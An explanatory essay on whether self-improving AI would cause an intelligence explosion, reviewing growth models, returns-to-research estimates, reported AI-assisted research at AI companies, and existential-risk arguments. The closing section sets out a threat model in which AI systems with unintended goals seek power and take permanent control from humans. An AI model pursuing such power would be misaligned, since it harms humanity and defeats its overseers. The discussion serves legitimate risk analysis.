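| Logistic | Starts like the exponential, with a ceiling of 1,000 | 31 | 506 | 970 | Never quite |
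| Hyperbolic | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | Infinite since year 4 | – | – | Just under 4 years |

Small differences in φ have large effects. If a quantity starts out growing fast enough to double every two years, raising φ from 1 to 1.1 makes it reach infinity after about 29 years. Almost nobody takes the infinity literally. Sandberg quotes the view that a mathematical singularity in a model is an idealisation, a sign that some abrupt change of regime will happen before the curve reaches infinity.

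Thorstad uses growth rates to show how much a singularity requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Even if it doubled every two years, the same rise would take twenty years, so most authors have assumed faster growth. In a hyperbolic example that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

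The growth also has to last. In the table, the logistic and exponential quantities are 31 and 32 after ten years, so an observer at that point would struggle to tell them apart. Thorstad gives world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model, which fitted a hyperbola to population growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population in 2026 is about 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

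### What a thousand times more intelligent would mean

Each of the curves above needs a number on its vertical axis. Population has a unit, but it isn't obvious what the unit would be for intelligence. IQ is unsuitable because a score records how someone ranks among other people. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70 in any sense that would make an IQ of 100,000 meaningful.

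Even a well-defined scale of intelligence can mislead, because a different scale can make the same progress look like an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play scores 1, and programs gradually approach it, so there is no explosion. But the same programs could equally well be scored as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.999 on the first scale goes from 10 to 1,000 on the second, and its new score tends to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for the real world.

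Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he objects to some of the figures given for its growth. One claim he discusses is that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. That figure equals 25 doublings, one every two years, which is the usual pace of improvement in computer hardware. If "intelligence" means computing power, the claim may be true, but then a thousandfold increase need not give machines any power over humanity's future. Advocates need an account of intelligence on which the huge numbers are both correct and important.

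The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made this complaint more bluntly after hearing Chalmers speak at the City University of New York. Chalmers's argument runs from AI to AI+ and then to AI++, but according to Pigliucci's post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Chalmers refused to define any of the three. Pigliucci called this a "pretty grave sin" in a philosophy talk. When audience members pressed him, Chalmers appealed to an unspecified quantity "G", linked in some unspecified way to other abilities.

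Chalmers's 2010 paper defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. These definitions presuppose that we can compare intelligence across very different systems and measure the gap between them. There is clearly a large gap between a person and a mouse, but that doesn't tell us what an equal gap above a person would look like.

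Chalmers uses the quantity G to get around this, and his paper explains it much better than Pigliucci's account of the talk suggests. G can be any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at building systems with more of it. Chalmers gives programming ability as an example. Suppose people can build a system with 10% more of G than they have. That system can build one with at least 10% more again, and after 49 such generations G has risen a hundredfold. The argument, which does not contain the word "intelligence", also requires another capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough, such as a particular kind of reasoning.

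This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks the argument fails because intelligence isn't one thing. It also helps answer Daniel Dennett's objection that any measure humans devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers responds in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

But the word "proportionately" brings back the measurement problem, because whether one program is 10% better than another depends on how we score programs. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, and he asks for a scale that fits our intuitive judgements. He also acknowledges a gap between G and H. Better programmers may turn out to be better scientists, but it is less clear that they would be any better at making peace, or any happier. The definition can't settle how far a rise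 in programming ability would affect the rest of life, so we would have to find that out.

### Speed without intelligence

Discussions of more powerful machines also often confuse thinking faster with thinking better. Hutter calls a rapid rise in computing resources a speed explosion, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. A computer that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, can become a million times faster without playing any better. Vinge similarly doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later turned the fast dog into an objection to the singularity itself. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his argument, a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

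Hutter also imagines a simulated society that runs on ever faster computers. If its inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, they notice nothing, except perhaps that the outside world seems to be slowing down. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow and may eventually look like random noise. The computers have gone through a speed explosion, but it is hard to identify anyone who has observed an intelligence explosion. If only the thinker speeds up, it can still make better decisions, because it has more time to reflect on each observation. Hutter suspects that this benefit is limited too, because a thinker can learn only so much from a fixed amount of information.

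Kurzweil's trend in computing is therefore weaker evidence for Good's explosion than it looks. But history might change abruptly without any gain in intelligence. If a thousand machines were no more intelligent than today's researchers but worked a thousand times faster, each could do a thousand years of thinking in a year, although they would still have to wait for physical experiments. For predicting what will happen to people, the intelligence of each machine may matter less than how much research they complete in total.

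### Measuring progress instead

Recent writers still use the phrase "intelligence explosion", but they tend to define it by the pace of research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about an argument in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents did not have to decide what intelligence is to answer, and the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

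In the same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, used a narrower and more definite measure in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less computing, and he puts a decade's worth at five orders of magnitude or more, which is roughly a threefold gain each year at the old pace. Compressed into one year, it would be a 100,000-fold gain, so a job that had needed 100,000 hours on a given computer would need one.

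In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which sorts explosions by what causes them. It describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone is enough to make AI progress rapid and accelerating. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chip design, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. The distinction affects how much warning people would get. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so the software loop has the shortest delays, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first.

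Another possible yardstick is the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long the tasks take people. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from a university course, cites METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months, and asks whether progress will stay on that curve or exceed it. A constant doubling time, however short, is exponential growth. If the doubling time kept shrinking, that would be the first sign of hyperbolic growth. The yardstick is hard to extend to longer tasks, though, because testing agents on year-long tasks requires tasks that would take a person a year.

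These measures largely address the charge of vagueness, at least for AI research itself. People who disagree about a software intelligence explosion can agree to watch whether software improves faster and faster while the hardware stays the same. Either view could be shown to be wrong, which is not true of many older claims about the singularity.

The answer is weaker for technology as a whole. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Checking this would require an estimate of how long the same discoveries would have taken without AI. Kurzweil used the same kind of unit in 2001, when he forecast that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade,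 which gives about 20,000 years if each decade is counted at its final rate, but nearer 15,000 if the rate rises smoothly. A unit that allows a difference of 5,000 years is probably best used only for rough comparisons.

The new measures mostly leave out the break in history. They specify a quantity and a rate of growth, the first two parts of the form that Eden and colleagues proposed, but there is no measure of Vinge's horizon or of the point at which humanity's fate passes to its machines. A 100,000-fold gain in efficiency might produce minds far beyond ours, or it might mainly make existing abilities very cheap. Software progress could also accelerate for a year and then stall when the easy improvements ran out. That might qualify as a software intelligence explosion, but a donor or government deciding whether to prioritise it over malaria or pandemics would still need a separate argument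 that it threatened people's lives or their control over the future.

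## Whether self-improving AI would lead to a singularity

A machine that can design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, though Good was sure it would. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin, with progress levelling off a little above human ability. Philosophers have debated this possibility since Chalmers's 2010 paper. More recently, economists have tried to measure it, partly with figures from AI companies whose systems now write much of their code.

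### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Every premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that wrecks the world's laboratories, a law against the research, and a machine's decision not to build a successor. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not count, because systems would then lack the ability itself. If every possible obstacle counted as a defeater, the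 argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to copy any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

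The step to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Some methods of making intelligent beings are hard to improve, such as human reproduction or copying a brain in software, where a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. But engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it working. An opponent of this step would have to hold that human intelligence is near some maximum, or that people can build machines as clever as themselves but no cleverer. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

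The step to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Steady gains of 10% would keep compounding. If instead a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine would still build a better one, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. An intelligence explosion therefore needs the thesis to hold, but Chalmers points out that it could hold for only one type of system, and for only a hundred generations or so, and still lead to superintelligence.

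He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he answers it in a few sentences. He argues that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, because small differences in design ability already have large effects among people. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

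Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Sceptics can agree that the thesis held then but deny that it will hold through a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does not show a designed system becoming a designer. AI systems have since begun to help build their successors, which partly fills that gap, but a few years of evidence cannot show that the thesis holds over many generations.

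### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses the same issue as a fraction, which Thorstad sets out as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Ten engineers working on an easy problem can therefore make faster progress than a thousand working on a hard one.

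Once a machine does its own design work, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Suppose that doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra optimisation power only offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is linear.

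Bostrom's argument needs recalcitrance to fall, and he cites history as evidence that it might. He argues that if AI systems double in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, each further unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort has risen sharply. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling took 18 times as much research at the end as at the start. On these figures, recalcitrance was rising, and it rose even faster if, as Thorstad thinks, intelligence grows more slowly than the number of transistors.

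Bostrom also describes several ways improvement might become easier. For instance, a simulated brain might run much faster after some simplification, or a system might absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these plausible as single improvements but sees no reason to expect a long series of them. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but Thorstad thinks this does little more than restate the hope that one will happen.

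### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad first objects that proponents of a singularity bear the burden of proof, though he does not claim that a singularity is impossible. Rapid growth that lasts until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people would be extraordinary, so he argues that it deserves a low credence without very strong evidence. This is reasonable, but more modest claims, such as that AI research will speed up tenfold for a few years, need less evidence.

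He next argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the remaining problems would be harder for machines too. Thorstad concedes that machines would find it easier to master a growing body of knowledge.

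Self-improvement could also stall because of bottlenecks, which are parts of AI research that are hard to speed up, such as building power stations or running slow experiments. If a process takes 100 hours and a new technique cuts 90 of them to almost nothing, the other 10 hours remain, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

His fourth objection is that there are physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. A software intelligence explosion would also, by definition, need no new chips, although it could not continue forever on existing ones.

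Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs to it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvement. But the evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

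Some of these examples are now out of date. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had improved exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete now meets that challenge. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses AI in its own research, in March 2024 AI could complete software tasks that take people four minutes, and two years later it could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. Thorstad also raised the possibility that algorithms were already close to the best achievable. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. Thorstad expected the end of Moore's law to slow the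 growth of hardware, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year as companies buy more chips.

These examples weaken Thorstad's case but don't refute it. Companies achieved this progress by rapidly increasing their spending on staff and chips, but Thorstad mainly asked whether growth would last through many orders of magnitude once machines had to sustain it themselves.

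### The returns-to-research test

Economists have a test for whether diminishing returns would slow self-improvement. In 2025 Anson Ho and Whitfill, of the research organisation Epoch AI, explained that it depends on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing can do, so doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

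Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and efficiency takes a year to double for the first time. Each doubling lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If the returns are 2, each further doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, so it takes about 70% as long. If the returns are 0.5, each further doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long.

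| Returns | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | About 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | About 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | About 1,000 years |

The test changes what Thorstad's figures for computer chips imply. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That gives returns of about 5, meaning about five doublings in transistors for each doubling of research effort. Chip research became much harder, but chips improved faster than the difficulty grew. They could not set off an explosion because people did the research. Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion in AI only if it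 falls quickly enough.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the test to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that software had probably improved faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their range for the returns as 1 to 4. Central estimates from other studies run from 0.83 for computer chess to Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models.

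*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The group behind the paper includes Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

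Ho and Whitfill warn against relying heavily even on their own estimates. One estimate measures research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out work in other fields that language models later borrowed, such as a technique from computer vision that most of them now use. The economic model behind the test also comes from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, that number might grow a thousandfold, and the model implausibly implies that an unlimited supply of researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once.

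### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the stock of computers stays the same, so they could have to wait for computing time.

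This could reverse the result of the test. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research, and human or AI labour for the other third. If computing does not grow, only labour's third counts, so returns of 1.89 become 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

Forethought replies that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that each experiment needs, so the same computers could run more and more experiments. Much depends on whether a trick that works on a tiny model usually works on a huge one. If it does, a fixed stock of computers will be enough for many experiments. If researchers instead have to test each idea at close to full scale, the computing power needed per experiment will grow as fast as the models do. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion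 is impossible in that case, but nobody knows whether such large tests are necessary. Ho and Whitfill propose to find out by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Until someone does, estimates that leave out experiments are probably best read as upper limits.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper addresses a different weakness in the test. If only the total amount of research labour matters, then enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and so, equally, is the idea that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

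Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. A software explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, as in Thorstad's example of the remaining 10 hours. Improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks without enlarging the AI workforce.

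AI capability seems to be improving fast enough to keep shrinking the bottleneck of work that needs people, which would make it matter less. Tadepalli estimates that each time METR's task length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If people still did a tenth of the work, their share would fall to 4% after one doubling and below 2% after two. Thorstad's tenfold limit would then rise to 25-fold after the first doubling and about 60-fold after the second.

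Efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit. Tadepalli puts the returns at 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that extend below 1 for both. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1, producing an explosion, in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that this does not mean an explosion has a 49% probability, because the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, which is also what existing studies disagree about most. There were no explosions in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one.

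Even with returns of 1.07, growth would not be very explosive for some time. By the arithmetic used in the table above, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold gain would take a little over eight years instead of ten. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it would make an explosion less likely.

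### What AI companies and researchers report

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. In May 2026, its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

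Claude has done best on problems with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. A skilled person might achieve a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. The models' average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

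Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and found that its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time. Anthropic has also hit a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Still, Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

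Other companies also rely on AI for much of their research. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of its business, and in July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the help, but not how much it speeds up research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete. They also quote Google, which reports using AI in almost all its coding, technical design and development of research ideas, though to degrees that vary by task.

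Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the gains reported so far come to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By their rough calculation, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points while staff productivity rose, by the staff's own generous estimate, fourfold, or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold rise. However, the researchers think the effect of each point is growing, so they do not rule out AI crossing the threshold soon.

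Researchers disagree about whether self-improving AI would lead to a singularity. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The most frequently mentioned limit was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

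Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company staff said that they had watched earlier objections fail, and sceptics said that companies want to impress investors. The sample was small and not random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predated most of the evidence from 2026.

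### A speed-up without a runaway loop

AI research could become much faster even if the returns are well below 1 and better software doesn't lead to more researchers. Suppose a company has done ten years of research at its present pace and the returns are 0.5. It then switches to AI researchers who do a hundred times as much work per year, and their number never grows. In the next year they do a century's worth of research at the old pace, and software efficiency rises 3.3-fold, compared with 5% at the old pace. The gain is only about 40% in the second year and about 20% in the third, because each improvement is harder than the last.

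Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands of people it employs now. Progress would not speed up in proportion, because these AI researchers would duplicate one another's work and compete for computers.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes self-improvement with a number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will spread. If it is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect shrinks. Extra money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing this number, so a short doubling time is poor evidence of a self-improvement loop. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles about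 every four months instead of seven, but Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounts for less than half of that growth and additional computing for the rest.

A loop may also have begun before anyone can see its effects, and companies that learn from one another could together form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would alone. Training time would still limit the loop's speed. If Burtsev's number were 2 and a new model took three months to train, the effect of an improvement could double only about every three months, however many researchers there were. The loop could also end when the remaining discoveries became too hard.

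Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI will be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. For example, if software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. They also think near-term acceleration is more likely in work that computers can check quickly, such as mathematics and programming, than in work that needs judgement or slow real-world trials. AI might then solve famous problems in mathematics and rapidly improve its own code while medicine, industry and politics changed much more slowly.

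## Why advanced technology is thought to threaten humanity's survival

Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and plagues for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence that none of them will wipe it out in the next century. It has no such record with dangers that have only recently appeared, so the case for expecting an existential catastrophe soon rests mainly on technology, especially engineered pathogens and AI.

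### Natural and human-made risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the length of time humanity has survived to limit how high the risk of extinction from all natural causes together could be. This method covers causes that a list of possible disasters might leave out. If the annual risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten threshold to the genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

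Survivorship bias could distort this evidence, because a species that died out early would have no scientists to study its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a long history is still informative, because if the risk were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would have done so unusually early and so would have short histories. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The correction would be much larger if science always took a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible.

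*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports another caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that an old hazard might do more damage now because modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not. This is probably a better reason to fear collapse than extinction, since early humans survived without power grids or world trade.

Humanity's record of surviving new dangers is short or nonexistent. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, this rules out only annual extinction risks above about 1 in 35, and a risk of 1 in 35 a year would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. There is no record for AI more capable than people. Bostrom concludes that humanity's long survival is no strong reason for optimism about such threats. It is no reason for pessimism either, so anyone who thinks the risk is large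 has to explain how the technology could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future. This is difficult even for nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, yet they think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back, because it cannot un-invent a technology. It has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

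He imagines a history in which nuclear weapons could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, because others would have had the same idea, and warning them would have meant explaining it. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass. But among millions of people able to destroy a city, some would have wanted to, whether from hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

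Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened extinction. He chose the lower threshold because a disaster of that size would justify drastic preventive measures.

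Advanced technology could cause devastation even if no one were malicious. If a new technology let a nuclear power destroy its rival's arsenal without fear of retaliation, both sides would have a reason to strike first. Millions of polluters could together cause a disaster that none of them intended. Scientists could also miscalculate. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. An earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere was fortunately correct.

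Engineered pathogens fit the hypothesis well. Bostrom argues that if five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a germ able to kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, since just one group would have to succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, shows that such groups exist. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They feared that immune systems would not recognise these bacteria, allowing them to spread through people, animals and plants.

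Killing everyone with a disease would be much harder than killing a billion people. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the disease would have to reach almost every human population and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. They think a pathogen is more likely to contribute to extinction alongside other disasters than to cause it alone. They cite one assessment that rates extinction caused mainly by an engineered pathogen as extremely unlikely, though Ord puts the risk this century as high as 1 in 30.

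Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. It is hard to test because it doesn't specify a date, so another century without a black ball would not refute it. Defences might also keep up with the dangers, for example if vaccines could be made fast enough to stop any new germ. The general protection he describes, much more intensive policing combined with effective global government, could itself make a permanent dictatorship easier to establish.

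### The argument about AI

In all these examples people cause the damage, whether through malice, fear or error. The argument about AI adds the possibility that the technology itself would act against people's wishes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), present the strongest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticise the book, consider it the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. The argument has five premises:

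1. People will build AI systems more capable than humans.
2. The goals of these systems may not be the ones their makers intended.
3. Power helps with most goals, so systems with the wrong goals would probably seek it.
4. Humans could lose control to such systems.
5. The loss would be permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of the claims that others qualify with "may", "probably" and "could". MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that makes many of the same points, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

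These premises do not include an intelligence explosion. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the danger of power-seeking and the prospect of rapid progress beyond human level as separate arguments. An explosion would make superhuman AI arrive sooner, but ordinary research could also produce it. How quickly people or machines build an AI system does not affect whether it has the wrong goals or would seek power to achieve them. An explosion matters most to the claim about control, because it could give one system a sudden lead over everyone else and leave no time to learn from failures.

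### Capability and unintended goals

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Within three days, the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human player. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge a computer by adding chips, while the birth canal limited the size of the human brain.

Go may be a misleading example, though. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each, while medicine and politics give much slower feedback. Progress in other areas has also been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's. It has spent years in that range. But gradual progress can still pass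 the human level, so this objection is mainly about timing.

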